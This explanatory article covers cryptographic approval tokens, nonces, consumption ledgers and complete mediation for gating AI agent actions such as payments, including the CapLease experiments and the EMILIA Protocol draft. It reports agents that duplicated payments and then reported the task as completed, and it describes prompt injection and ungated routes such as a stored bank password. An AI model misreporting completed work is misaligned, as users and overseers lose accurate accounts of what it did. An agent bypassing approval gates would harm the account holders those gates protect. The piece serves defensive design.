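# Replay protection and closing alternate paths in systems that gate AI agent actions with cryptographic approvals

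## How an approval is tied to one action, and the ways it can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads a task and a list of tools, such as a payment service or a file system, and writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) locate the security problem at the point where the tool is invoked, because that is when a plan in text begins to affect somebody's account or data.

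An AI agent can look up a bank balance twice without harm, but sending a payment twice, or once to the wrong person, does harm. Some operators therefore let an agent take risky actions only with an approval, which is a decision, made by a person or under a policy, that one particular action may go ahead. The approval is sent as a token, a signed or authenticated data object, to software called the gate. The gate checks the token and either refuses the action or passes the call to the target system, the service where the effect takes place (some papers call it the sink). The system must stop one approval from producing two effects, and it must leave no way to produce the effect without going through the gate.

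The example throughout is a single payment, adapted from *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an agent to pay a supplier. The agent proposes a $500 transfer, the user confirms it on a screen, and the bank should then make exactly one $500 transfer to that supplier. This is harder with an agent than with a web form for two reasons. Agents replan, retry after timeouts, hand work to other agents and resume after crashes, so they routinely repeat requests even without an attacker. They also read web pages and emails written by strangers, who can plant text that the model follows as if the user had written it. This is usually called prompt injection.

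### Building the token

The token has to identify the action, because whoever held a token containing only the user's name and the word "approved" could attach it to any transfer. It therefore carries a hash of the approved transfer. A hash is the output of a function that turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256). *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) describes the property this requires, under the name "characteristic function". Given a message and its value, it is hard to find another sensible message with the same value. The gate computes the hash again from the call it is about to forward, and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. An attacker who swaps the supplier's account number, or changes 500 to 5,000, changes the hash, so the gate refuses the call.

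Programs may write the same action in different ways. One may write the amount as 500 and another as 500.00, or list the payee before the amount. The gate must therefore first convert each call to a canonical action, a standard form for the action and its arguments. Xu and colleagues build theirs from the user, the operation, the complete arguments and the resource affected. Each tool needs its own rules, which must give the same form to calls with the same effect and different forms to calls whose differences matter for security. Their gate rejects any call it cannot convert to this form. They also warn that writing the fields in a fixed order is not enough, since two texts with the same field order can still describe the same transfer in different ways.

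Designers have to choose which fields go into the canonical form. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026), which deals with tampering between a model provider and an agent, reduces each response to its ordered tool calls and the marker for why the model stopped. Covering more risks rejecting honest messages, and covering less leaves fields unsigned that change what the agent executes. For the $500 transfer, the hash should cover the currency and, less obviously, the payment reference, because the supplier may use the reference to decide whose invoice to credit.

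Comparing hashes also assumes that no two actions have the same hash. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules for agents, has two implementations. The reference version, written in Python, compares hashes and assumes there are no collisions, while the deployed version, written in the proof language Lean, compares the full structures.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed security advisories from three deployed agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the effect that the software executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. This kind of mismatch can therefore occur without a race condition. In the other five, the approval survived a change in the facts it depended on. Santos-Grueiro classified the advisories himself and proposes a remedy for both faults. Because the sample contains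 only fixed flaws, it does not show how often such failures occur.

Anyone can compute a hash, so the token also needs proof of who issued it. A message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that depends on a secret key, can provide this. The issuer computes the MAC over the token's contents, and the gate recomputes it with the same key and checks that the two codes match. HMAC-SHA256 is a common construction. If any covered field changes, the codes no longer match, and under the standard assumption about HMAC, an attacker without the key has only a negligible chance of producing a valid code for new contents.

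Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. Needham and Schroeder require more of a signature: the originator must be able to do something that the recipient cannot. A public-key signature meets this requirement because the approver signs with a private key and the gate checks with a public key that can't be used to sign. If several gates share a MAC key, an intruder who takes over one can forge approvals for the others. And if the user later disputes the $500, an outsider can't tell from a MAC whether the user's side or the gate's side produced it. Where one service both issues and checks the tokens, neither problem matters much and a MAC is enough.

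Security depends at least as much on which component holds the key as on the algorithm. In the protocol of *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the agent's client computes an HMAC over the session, the tool and a hash of the arguments. If an injection causes the model to make a call, that call passes through the same client and gets a valid code. Because the client attaches the code automatically, the code confirms the call's source and integrity but not that anyone intended or approved it. A separate permission table limits the damage, but an injected call to an allowed tool with allowed arguments passes both checks. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model only proposes actions and has no credentials for the payment service, and a different component issues the tokens.

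The token also names its audience, the gate or service for which the issuer made it. If the user's bank ran two gates with separate records of used tokens, a token without an audience would pass once at each, and the supplier would receive $1,000. Needham and Schroeder faced the same kind of gap in a key-exchange protocol. If the server's reply left out the intended partner's name, an intruder could alter the request and leave the caller talking to the wrong party. Xu and colleagues add the executor's identity, so that a second agent cannot use a token it has copied from the first.

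An expiry time limits how long a forgotten or stolen token can be misused, but it doesn't protect against changes that happen before the token expires. For example, the supplier's invoice could be cancelled a minute after the user confirms. *Insuring Every Action* therefore adds a version number for the policy and a hash of the data the decision was based on. If those data have changed, the token no longer works for the original action.

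The last field is the nonce, a value meant for a single use. Its purpose shows when the user owes the same supplier two separate payments of $500. The canonical actions may be identical, and so would be their hashes. Without a nonce, the gate cannot tell a second approval from a copy of the first. With one, it can write each used nonce into a consumption store, a durable record of what has already served, and refuse any token whose nonce is there. The nonce achieves nothing without that store. Put together, the token for the transfer looks like this:

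```
action_hash   SHA-256 of the canonical transfer
audience      the payment gate at the user's bank
expiry        ten minutes after the confirmation
nonce         128 random bits
signature     the approver's signature over the four fields above
```

Actual tokens differ somewhat from this pattern. In the prototype from *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the MAC covers a token identifier, the tool's name, the scope, the issuer, and the issue and expiry times. Such a token can be used only once, but the tool's arguments can be anything the scope allows. A variant in the same paper binds the token to a hash of the arguments and a nonce.

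### Telling a fresh token from a copy

A copied token carries the same valid signature as the original. Presenting a token again after its first use is called replay, and protocol designers have long used nonces, timestamps and counters against it.

Needham and Schroeder introduced their nonce, a value "used only once", to help two computers communicate securely. Computer A includes a nonce when it asks a trusted server for a new key to share with computer B. The server's encrypted reply repeats the nonce, so A can verify that the reply answers this request and is not a recording of an earlier one. A then forwards the part of the reply that contains the key to B. Without a further check, B would have to store every earlier key indefinitely to be sure that this one is new. B therefore sends A its own nonce, encrypted with the new key, and A must return that number minus one.

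Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco found the gap in their 1981 paper, *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*. An intruder who has learned an old key can send B the recorded message that contains it. B replies with an encrypted nonce, which the intruder decrypts and answers correctly. Schroeder, Gifford and Needham restated the criticism in *Authentication Revisited*, writing that the intruder could impersonate A indefinitely. Denning and Sacco proposed putting the time in the message so that B could reject an old one, which also eliminated two handshake messages.

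Needham and Schroeder had avoided timestamps because these require a reliable clock across the network. They made one exception, for electronic mail, which is the closest precedent for an approval token. The sender may be gone when the mail arrives, so the recipient cannot send back a challenge. Similarly, the user who confirms the $500 may have closed the application before the gate sees the token. The mail recipient keeps a register of sender-timestamp pairs and rejects an item if its pair is already on the register or its timestamp is older than a fixed interval T. The recipient can delete entries older than T because it would reject those items anyway, and this keeps the register small.

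Suppose the user confirms the transfer at 12:00 and the token expires at 12:10. The gate uses the token at 12:01 and records its nonce. A copy that arrives at 12:05 fails because the nonce is in the store. By 12:11 a copy fails because the token has expired, so the gate no longer needs the stored nonce. If the gate deleted the nonce at 12:04, it would accept a copy for the six minutes until 12:10. It would also accept a copy if its clock jumped back to a time before the expiry after the nonce was deleted. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* contains a current version of the scheme for records in a data store, with a 300-second window, a five-second tolerance for records dated in the future, and a set of records already used.

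A counter needs less memory. The sender numbers its messages, and the receiver stores one number and accepts only the next. Needham and Schroeder suggested numbering the blocks of a conversation from a secret random start, so that an intruder who had counted earlier packets still could not guess the number for a forged one. Counters work well for a single ordered stream but less well for approvals, because two approvals may arrive out of order, and a strict counter then rejects a valid token. Resetting the counter also makes old messages acceptable again. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* puts the probability of a replay under its counter scheme at zero, but only until the counter's state is reset. A consumption store has the same weakness, because restoring it from yesterday's backup loses today's entries. Xu and colleagues assume a record that nobody can roll back.

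### Why 128 random bits are enough

If issuers draw nonces at random, two tokens could receive the same nonce by accident. The chance follows from the same reasoning as the birthday problem, in which a room of 23 people more likely than not contains two with the same birthday. What counts is the number of pairs. N nonces form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly N²/2. Two random values of 128 bits coincide with probability 1/2^128. Multiplying the two gives an estimate for at least one coincidence:

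p ≈ N² / 2^129

With random 128-bit nonces, the probability that any two of a trillion approvals share a nonce is about 1.5 × 10^−15. A 50% chance of a collision requires about 2.2 × 10^19 nonces, which a service issuing a billion every second would take nearly 700 years to reach. With 32-bit nonces, it requires only about 77,000, which a busy payment service could issue in a day.

If a nonce repeated by accident, the gate would find it in its store and wrongly refuse a valid token. The user would have to confirm again, but no second transfer would occur. Guessing nonces doesn't help an attacker, because the signature covers them. The estimate assumes good randomness, since a generator that starts twice from the same saved state repeats its output, whatever the nonce length.

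Hashes need twice the length because an attacker can compute them privately and in bulk, looking for a harmless transfer and a harmful one with the same hash, and then ask the user to approve the harmless one. By the same estimate, finding such a pair with a 256-bit hash is expected to take about 2^128 attempts, far more than an attacker could make.

### The order of the checks

Once the gate has a token, it converts the proposed call to canonical form, compares the hash, verifies the signature, audience and expiry, marks the nonce as used, and forwards the call. The gate in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) follows this general order. It canonicalizes the action, checks the authority for it, marks the permission as used in a ledger, and only then executes the action.

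If the nonce is marked before the transfer and the bank's server is down, the approval is used up even though no money has moved. *Agenra* explicitly accepts this, so a tool that fails still uses up its permit. Marking the nonce afterwards is worse for payments, because a crash between the transfer and the mark leaves a token that still works. Santos-Grueiro wants to remove the gap by having the target system use up the permission and apply the effect in one indivisible step. That requires a check inside the bank, which an operator who only calls the bank's interface cannot add. The bank can still help by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognise a retry and return the first result without paying again.

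### Every route to the effect

All of this assumes that the transfer goes through the gate. The theory of how to ensure that comes from operating systems. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the United States Air Force on computers whose users had different security clearances. The report's central idea is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

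On a Honeywell machine of the time, the check on memory access did not always run. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

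Anderson drew a general rule from the second requirement that any program for which the check is suspended is part of the security mechanism, and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. For example, a gate may guard the payment tool while the agent can also run shell commands on a machine where the bank password is stored in a file. The agent can then pay the supplier directly, without an approval. Under Anderson's rule, this makes the language model part of the security mechanism, but nobody can analyse a large language model to the standard he had in mind.

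Complete mediation is the broader principle that every access to a protected object must be checked. Xu and colleagues credit it to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 work. It applies during recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and under it any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check should be treated with skepticism. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by calling for a decision at each tool call instead of one broad credential at the start of a session. Neither idea establishes that the approval itself is genuine. Anderson explicitly left identifying users and protecting communications to other measures, and in an approval system the signature has to provide that assurance.

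### Five ways to a wrong or second transfer

1. The old token comes back. The agent, or someone who copied the token, presents it again after the bank has paid. The nonce and the consumption store stop this, provided that the store survives restarts and every gate in the audience uses the same one.

2. A new token appears for the old approval. The bank pays, but its acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, and the issuer makes a second token with a new nonce from the same confirmation. Every field is valid, so no check on the token alone can help. The issuer has to remember the approval itself. Xu and colleagues call any use of an approval beyond its allowance semantic replay.

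3. The arguments change. The user approves $500 to the supplier, and the call that runs sends $5,000, or sends $500 to somebody else. The hash stops this if it covers every argument that matters and the gate computes it from the call that will actually run.

4. Two uses arrive at the same moment. Two worker processes present the token together, the gate looks up the nonce for each, finds it unused both times, and forwards both calls. Checking and marking must form one indivisible operation, for instance an insertion that the database accepts only once for each nonce.

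5. The transfer takes a route without a gate. The agent uses a stored password, a second payment tool that the operator forgot, or an administrator's interface, and never presents a token at all. Such a route is an alternate path.

Xu and colleagues list seven failures, most of which fit under these headings. They split the reissued token into more than one case, add the use of a token by the wrong executor, and treat a crash with an unknown outcome as a separate case. They don't list the ungated route because their system limits how often an approval can take effect at a tool boundary it already controls.

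Replay, reissue, altered arguments and simultaneous use are problems with what the token covers or what the issuer and the gate record about it, so better tokens and records can fix them. An ungated route is a flaw in the system around the approval, and adding fields to the token can't close it. The system's builder has to find every credential and interface that leads to the bank, then decide whether to put the gate in the agent's software or at the bank itself.

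## One approval, several tokens: the CapLease experiments

A consumption store can't recognise a second token made for the same approval, because the second token has a new nonce. The $500 transfer can go wrong this way without any attacker:

1. The user confirms the transfer. The issuer makes token A, and the gate checks it, records its nonce and forwards the payment.
2. The bank pays the supplier $500, but its acknowledgement gets lost on the way back.
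3. The agent sees only that no answer came. It concludes that the payment is still outstanding and asks to make it again.
4. The issuer finds a valid confirmation for exactly this transfer, so it makes token B with a new nonce.
5. The gate finds nothing wrong with token B, and the bank pays another $500.

The supplier now has $1,000, although the agent used each token only once. This is semantic replay, and Xu and colleagues designed a system called CapLease to prevent it. They tested the system themselves and reported the results in a preprint.

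### What the system has to count

To limit how many times an approval can be used, the system must identify the approval independently of any token. Xu and colleagues do this with an authorization instance, which has three parts. The action identity, σ, stands for the canonical action, here the $500 transfer to this supplier. The confirmation event, e_u, is the particular occasion on which the user agreed. The budget, b, is the number of executions the user allowed, here one.

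The confirmation event matters when the user owes the supplier two payments of $500. Both payments have the same σ, but the user confirms twice, which creates two events and therefore two instances, so the bank should pay twice. A retry after a lost acknowledgement repeats both σ and e_u, so it belongs to the existing instance, however many tokens the agent collects.

For an authorization instance I with budget b, CapLease is meant to keep three bounds:

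```
issued(I)   ≤ b    execution rights the issuer hands out
admitted(I) ≤ b    executions the gate lets through
effects(I)  ≤ b    transfers the bank carries out
```

In the example, b is 1 and all three counts reach 2. The bounds are separate because a different component controls each count, and the gate's operator usually doesn't control the bank.

Xu and colleagues argue that an issuer cannot enforce even the issuance bound if it remembers only token identifiers. When the agent requests token B, the transfer and the confirmation are the same as before and the nonce is again unused, so an issuer that checks only those facts must give the same answer as the first time. To refuse, it must remember that this confirmation has already produced a right to pay, and it must keep that record through restarts and restored backups.

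### Issued, Prepared, Committed

CapLease keeps this memory in a transactional ledger, a database that carries out each group of changes completely or not at all. The ledger has a slot for each execution the budget allows, and each slot moves through three states.

A slot starts as Issued. The ledger accepts only one authorization record for any pair of σ and e_u, so when the agent retries after the timeout, the issuer cannot create another record for the same decision. Before anything goes to the bank, the gate moves the slot to Prepared in one indivisible step. If two worker processes arrive together, the gate gives the slot to one and rejects the other. The slot has an idempotency key k, which stays the same for every attempt at this execution. Once the bank's result arrives, the slot becomes Committed.

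What recovery has to do after a crash depends on the last state in the ledger:

| Last recorded state | What may have happened at the bank | What recovery does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issued | Nothing yet | Continues with the same slot |
| Prepared | The transfer may or may not have gone through | Sends the same request again with key k |
| Committed | The transfer went through | Sends nothing more |

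The lost acknowledgement is the Prepared case, and the bank returns the result of the first transfer when it receives the same key again. CapLease has a separate state for a request whose outcome is still unknown, so it doesn't have to choose between marking an approval as used too early and marking it too late. *Matoi* (2026), a related runtime for authorizing agent actions, has a similar rule for resuming a reserved step after a restart. It rechecks the current evidence and authority but does not deduct the reservation from the budget again.

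If the user revokes the approval while the slot is still Issued, the gate can no longer prepare the slot. When a revocation and a Prepare step arrive together, the ledger must put one first. If Prepare comes first, the request may already have been sent, and revoking the approval won't return the money.

Delegation uses the same ledger. If the agent hands the payment to a second agent, which hands it to a third, any token made along the way draws on the original authorization instance, so delegating doesn't multiply the budget. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft with experimental status, handles delegation by moving part of a parent's budget to the child before the child can act. Its budgets can be sums of money, and an operation with an unknown outcome counts as spent if it may have had an effect. An agent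 with $2,500 would have $2,000 left after a $500 payment that may have gone through.

Schrock also requires every executor that can draw on a budget to use the same atomic store. This condition applies to CapLease too, because two ledgers that don't share records would each accept the pair of σ and e_u once.

### When the bank ignores the key

The ledger can enforce the bounds on issuance and admission by itself, but the bound on effects also depends on the bank. Suppose the bank's interface accepts k but ignores it, and the gate crashes after the bank has paid but before the slot becomes Committed. Recovery finds the slot Prepared and sends the request again, and the bank pays again. The ledger still shows one right issued and one execution admitted, but there are two transfers. If recovery instead sends nothing, and the original request never reached the bank, the supplier gets no money.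 Xu and colleagues included a target system without idempotency as a negative control, and it produced the duplicates.

Checking the account history before paying again prevents a double payment if the first transfer is already visible there. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this check cannot work in general. After a timeout, the request may be lost, so that the bank never executes it, or it may still be in transit, so that the bank executes it later. The account history looks the same in both cases until the transfer appears. A recovery procedure that always finishes the job within some time T when the request is lost must resend it within that time. Because the history is the same when the request is only delayed, the procedure resends it then too. If the delay is longer than T plus the time the history takes to update, the original transfer also goes through and the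 supplier gets paid twice.

A known limit on the delay would solve this, because the agent could wait until the limit had passed and then check, but Li notes that few interfaces document one. In simulations with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy that assumed a one-hour limit achieved exactly-once results in 84% of episodes and took about 50 simulated minutes per episode. Combining idempotency keys on every write with software that attached them achieved exactly-once results in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half.

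*FinalityBench* (2026) poses the problem with 45 pairs of payment cases. In each pair, the records in four systems look the same when the agent must decide, and two authoritative status checks both return "unknown". One payment will later settle and the other will fail permanently. The benchmark doesn't prove that the two cases stay indistinguishable if the agent waits or retries with a key, and waiting may be the best first move in both.

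With a working key, recovery can proceed without determining which situation applies. The original request and the retry both carry k, so the bank executes whichever arrives first and treats the other as a repeat. For this to work, the bank has to reserve k in one indivisible step when a request arrives, just as the gate has to do with a nonce. Comparing k with a list of completed payments is not enough. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulates a service that does only that. The first request is still pending when the retry arrives, so the service finds no completed payment under the key and executes the retry. The first request then finishes without another check, which produces two effects under one key.

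The bank also has to keep the key for long enough. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives its models a simulated contract in which the service keeps keys for 24 hours. After that, a repeated key no longer justifies a retry. Real services set similar conditions. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes the payment company Stripe's contract as having parameter checks and retention rules, so it does not permanently guarantee exactly-once execution. If a CapLease slot stays Prepared through a long outage, the bank may no longer have k. Somebody then has to find out what happened to the first request before the gate sends anything.

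Deriving the key is easy to get wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it as a hash of the agent, the type of action, the arguments and a time interval. Retries inside the paper's wrapper reuse the key, but the key changes if the agent makes the call afresh in the next interval or another agent takes over the work. Two intended, identical payments of $500 within one interval would get the same key, and the bank would drop one of them. CapLease avoids both mistakes by attaching the key to a slot in the authorization instance, so the key doesn't depend on the time or the agent's identity.

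Language models shouldn't choose the key either. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the valid key for an operation along with an invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two other models chose correctly every time, so the weakness is specific to particular models, but a ledger that holds the key removes it for all of them.

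Li measured how much keys reduce duplicate effects. In the original simulation, only a few of the services accepted keys, and agents duplicated an effect in 28% of episodes. When every write accepted a key, the rate fell to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still in transit caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had carried no key did. The services were simulated, but the results agree with the negative control in the CapLease experiments, and Li had no stake in CapLease.

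*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a design that records the idempotency key at the target system itself. One durable step marks both the ticket and the key as used and admits the request to the target, so a fresh ticket for the same task and request cannot take effect afterward. A caller who gets no valid receipt must look up the outcome and may not submit an equivalent action as if the first had failed. This gives much the same protection as CapLease, but only where the operator can place that step at the target.

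### How often agents ask again

The case for CapLease depends partly on how often agents repeat a request. Xu and colleagues gave 282 actions to models from three families, each under four uncertain outcomes and with three random seeds, which makes 3 × 282 × 4 × 3 = 10,152 runs. They counted the runs in which the agent proposed an equivalent action again:

| What the agent experienced | Runs with a repeated request |
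| --- | --- |
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |
| All four together | 39.8% (4,036 runs) |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36.0% to 44.0%. An issuer that tracked only token identifiers rejected the old token every time but issued a new one for all 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease issued no new tokens for these requests, and the legitimate first action always succeeded.

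These percentages measure requests, and a repeated request can be reasonable. If the first payment failed, for example, the agent should ask again. But the issuer's design can't assume that repeated requests are rare.

The 39.8% probably doesn't carry over to other setups. Li ran 25,930 episodes across nine recent models and counted duplicate effects. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the effect in 0.5% of episodes. They had instructions to do everything exactly once, and they usually checked whether the first attempt had worked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Without the exactly-once instruction, the duplicate rate for faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across the models tested.

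Wording can also keep agents from retrying when they need to. Retinraj tested two OpenAI models on tasks where the first write had never happened, so a retry was necessary. With the original instructions, the models recovered correctly in only 39 of 576 episodes and otherwise left the work undone. They succeeded in all 576 when given a recovery procedure and a sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to effects, not attempts. In later runs, the explanatory sentence alone was enough in 276 of 288 episodes. An experimenter can therefore greatly change the rate of repeated requests with a sentence or two, and a prompt that discourages them may stop the agent from finishing the job.

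Better models don't eliminate the problem. Li found that the same six strong models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes when the first request was still in transit, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. With double delivery, the agent never sees an error, so it can't prevent the duplicate by being careful. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a user reading the report would have had no reason to check the account.

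### What the other defenses caught

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with several defenses on 282 matched workflows. Each workflow contained an ordinary attack from outside, a tampered tool label, a change of arguments, a legitimate action and a replay. The table gives the share of workflows in which each kind of failure got through:

| System | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token executed twice |
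| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority checks only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Consumption record only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority checks with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

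The rows for authority checks only and for a consumption record only show nearly opposite results. A consumption record alone limits an approval to one use even if nobody should have given that approval, so it needs a separate check on who authorized the action. CapLease is meant to run behind such a check.

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems that decide whether an agent may make a particular call. They stopped most unauthorized first actions. PACT and AIRGuard differed by only one workflow in 282, which is too little to rank them. All three let through every reissued token and every double execution because they keep no durable count of how often an agent has used an approval. The 100% figures mainly reflect this missing feature, which an operator could add to any of the three.

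SUDP comes closer. The user's side signs a grant for one exact operation, and the agent never holds the underlying secret. SUDP refused a second use of the same grant in every workflow but allowed a new grant under the same confirmation. The seriousness of this gap depends on how an operator obtains grants. If software signs them based on an earlier confirmation, as the test assumes, the second $500 goes out unnoticed. If a person has to sign each one, the repeated request at least triggers another prompt, though the person may mistake it for the first and approve it.

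The most informative comparison is with the Server Ledger, which keeps the same durable records as CapLease in one central service, without the signed lease that CapLease passes between components. It matched CapLease in every column, so the protection comes from the records. Xu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and present the lease as a way to hand authority between separate components so that each can authenticate and inspect it. An operator whose issuer and gate already share a database can get the same protection against double payment with a uniqueness constraint, a few states and a stable key.

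### Races, crashes and the zeros in the results

Xu and colleagues also tried to break both designs, using 282 cases of each kind of test. They requested fresh tokens, replayed old confirmations, tried to use one approval twice at the same time, stole tokens before use, and retried after crashes. They also passed authority through two levels of delegation, altered delegated actions, and raced revocation against the Prepare step. No case produced a counterexample for either design. They repeated the race between revocation and the Prepare step 50 times per action on each design, for a total of 28,200 races.

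Some of these zeros were almost guaranteed, because a database with a working uniqueness constraint on σ and e_u always rejects a second record for the same pair. A single success would have meant a bug in the database or in the code that uses it. The tests are useful for finding such bugs, but 0 of 282 can't be applied to a bank as a measured failure rate, and repeating the test on more actions would add little.

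The race and crash tests are more informative, because such code tends to fail when two operations overlap or a process stops halfway. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 schedules of injected faults. No used approval became usable again, the gate admitted no execution beyond the budget, and no duplicate effect occurred as long as the target system honoured the idempotency key. They also tried budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 in 7,896 tests. All 1,128 legitimate configurations used their full budget, so the system wasn't safe simply because it refused everything. But the designers chose the fault schedules and supplied the target system, so the results don't cover a bank that restores its own database from a backup or discards an idempotency key early.

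The ledger adds little delay compared with the time a language model needs to choose an action. The three steps from issue to commit took 0.92 milliseconds on average and 1.41 at the 95th percentile, and the system handled 4,650 operations a second with eight workers. A ledger spread over several data centres would probably be slower because it would have to coordinate across a network.

An agent may give up or repeat the same steps after a refusal. On 100 recovery tasks, agents safely completed 9 without further help, 37 when the gate returned structured feedback, and 55 when the reason for the refusal guided their replanning. Preventing the second payment is thus considerably easier than getting the agent to carry on sensibly afterwards.

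### Equivalent calls and wrong labels

The uniqueness rule works only if the gate recognises a repeated action. If it gives 500 and 500.00 different action identities, the ledger has no record for the new pair of σ and e_u, so the rule misses the repeat. The opposite error, giving two different transfers the same identity, would let an approval for one authorise the other.

Xu and colleagues tested 648 pairs of calls. Canonicalization rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%, and no two different actions received the same identity. If the percentages refer to all 648 pairs, the number of unrecognized pairs fell from 90 to 6. An attacker who finds one of those six can use it repeatedly, so the rate at which random variants get through understates the risk. *Faramesh* (2026), another system that checks agent actions before execution,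 also relies on a canonical form that is supposed to be identical for all calls with the same meaning. The 0.9% left in the CapLease tests shows that even rules written for a particular tool can fail to recognize some equivalent calls.

The gate also uses labels to determine which tools need an approval. Each label marks a tool as read-only or as having side effects. With correct labels and correct records of where information came from, none of 9,584 test cases led to an unsafe execution. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 cases (97.1%) did. When they let material from outside sources count as the user's own authority, 94.1% did. Leaving out the organization's policy led to unsafe executions in only 1.5% of cases.

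The exact percentages depend on how the designers built the test set. There were 282 actions, and 282 cases stayed safe in the label test and 564, twice as many, in the test with outside material. This suggests that the cases come from templates applied to every action, so a different mix of templates would give different percentages. Whatever the mix, a payment tool mislabelled as read-only is an alternate path, because the agent can call it without an approval and the ledger has nothing to count.

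Signing the labels helps against tampering. Xu and colleagues took 74 tool descriptions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks on agents, and tried five ways of deciding which tools were dangerous. The methods that judged a tool by its name or the text of its description accepted all 27 high-risk tools when the test hid them inside generic wrapper tools. Unsigned labels failed in all 27 cases where an attacker changed them. Authenticated labels stopped both attacks and still admitted all 47 harmless tools in wrappers. But a signature can't correct a label that its author got wrong, which was the error behind the 97.1%, so somebody still has to read each tool's code and decide what it does.

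### Replications and replies

No independent group appears to have repeated the CapLease experiments. In September 2026, the paper's Hugging Face page showed no comments and no linked models or datasets. Xu and colleagues say their supplement contains the configurations, the commands to regenerate the results and the row-level outputs, so a replication should be feasible.

Two later papers cite CapLease but do not run it. Liu and colleagues describe it as binding repeated authorization to durable state, and add that preventing duplicate effects still requires an idempotent target. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) lists the same dependence and notes that CapLease has no theorem about budgets that agents divide among themselves and keep spending while the network between them is down, a limit that matters for larger systems.

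Li's study is the closest independent evidence, and it supports the argument about idempotency keys with different models and tasks. Its software attaches keys to individual calls and keeps no record of user confirmations, so the study doesn't test whether one confirmation can produce several tokens. So far only the designers of CapLease have tested that.

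## Human approvals with a consumption record: the EMILIA Protocol draft

CapLease counts how often an agent uses a confirmation but relies on another component to establish that the right person gave it. The EMILIA Protocol starts with how that person gives approval. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) observes that a human approval is usually a click in a workflow tool, and that whoever runs the tool controls the database that records it. The protocol replaces the click with a signature from a key that the approver holds, and adds a consumption record so that the approval works only once.

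The EMILIA Protocol draft is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that any individual may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc. is the only author. The header gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but an author can write that without anyone's agreement. In August 2026 the IETF's tracker listed the draft as an individual submission with no stream and no intended status, so it is one company's proposal and not an adopted standard. The text changes quickly. Version 6 came out on 6 July and version 12 on 16 August, and the format that carries the signatures to the gate appeared only in version 11, a week before version 12. Version 12 was still the newest at the start of September.

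### From a wire request to a receipt

The draft's example is a wire of $2.4 million. A finance agent asks the treasury system to release it, and the firm's policy for wires over $100,000 calls for two approvers, here the controller and the treasurer. With the times from the example, the request goes through these steps:

1. At 17:21:04 the agent proposes the wire. Software writes it down as an Action Object, a JSON document with the type of action, the target system, the amount, the currency, a hash of the beneficiary's account, the agent, the policy and the time of the request.
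2. The software puts the Action Object into canonical form and computes its SHA-256 hash, the action hash.
3. One second later the orchestrator, a service that routes requests to approvers, prepares an Authorization Context for each approver. It contains the action hash, a hash of the policy, the approver's identifier, the audience, a nonce and an expiry time, here 15 minutes away.
4. The controller looks at the transfer on a phone or computer. The device asks for a fingerprint or PIN and, at 17:24:40, signs the hash of the controller's context. The treasurer signs a separate context in the same way.
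5. The Action Object, the contexts and the signatures go to the treasury system in an Authorization Bundle.
6. The treasury system checks the bundle, marks the approval as used at 17:25:02 and releases the wire.
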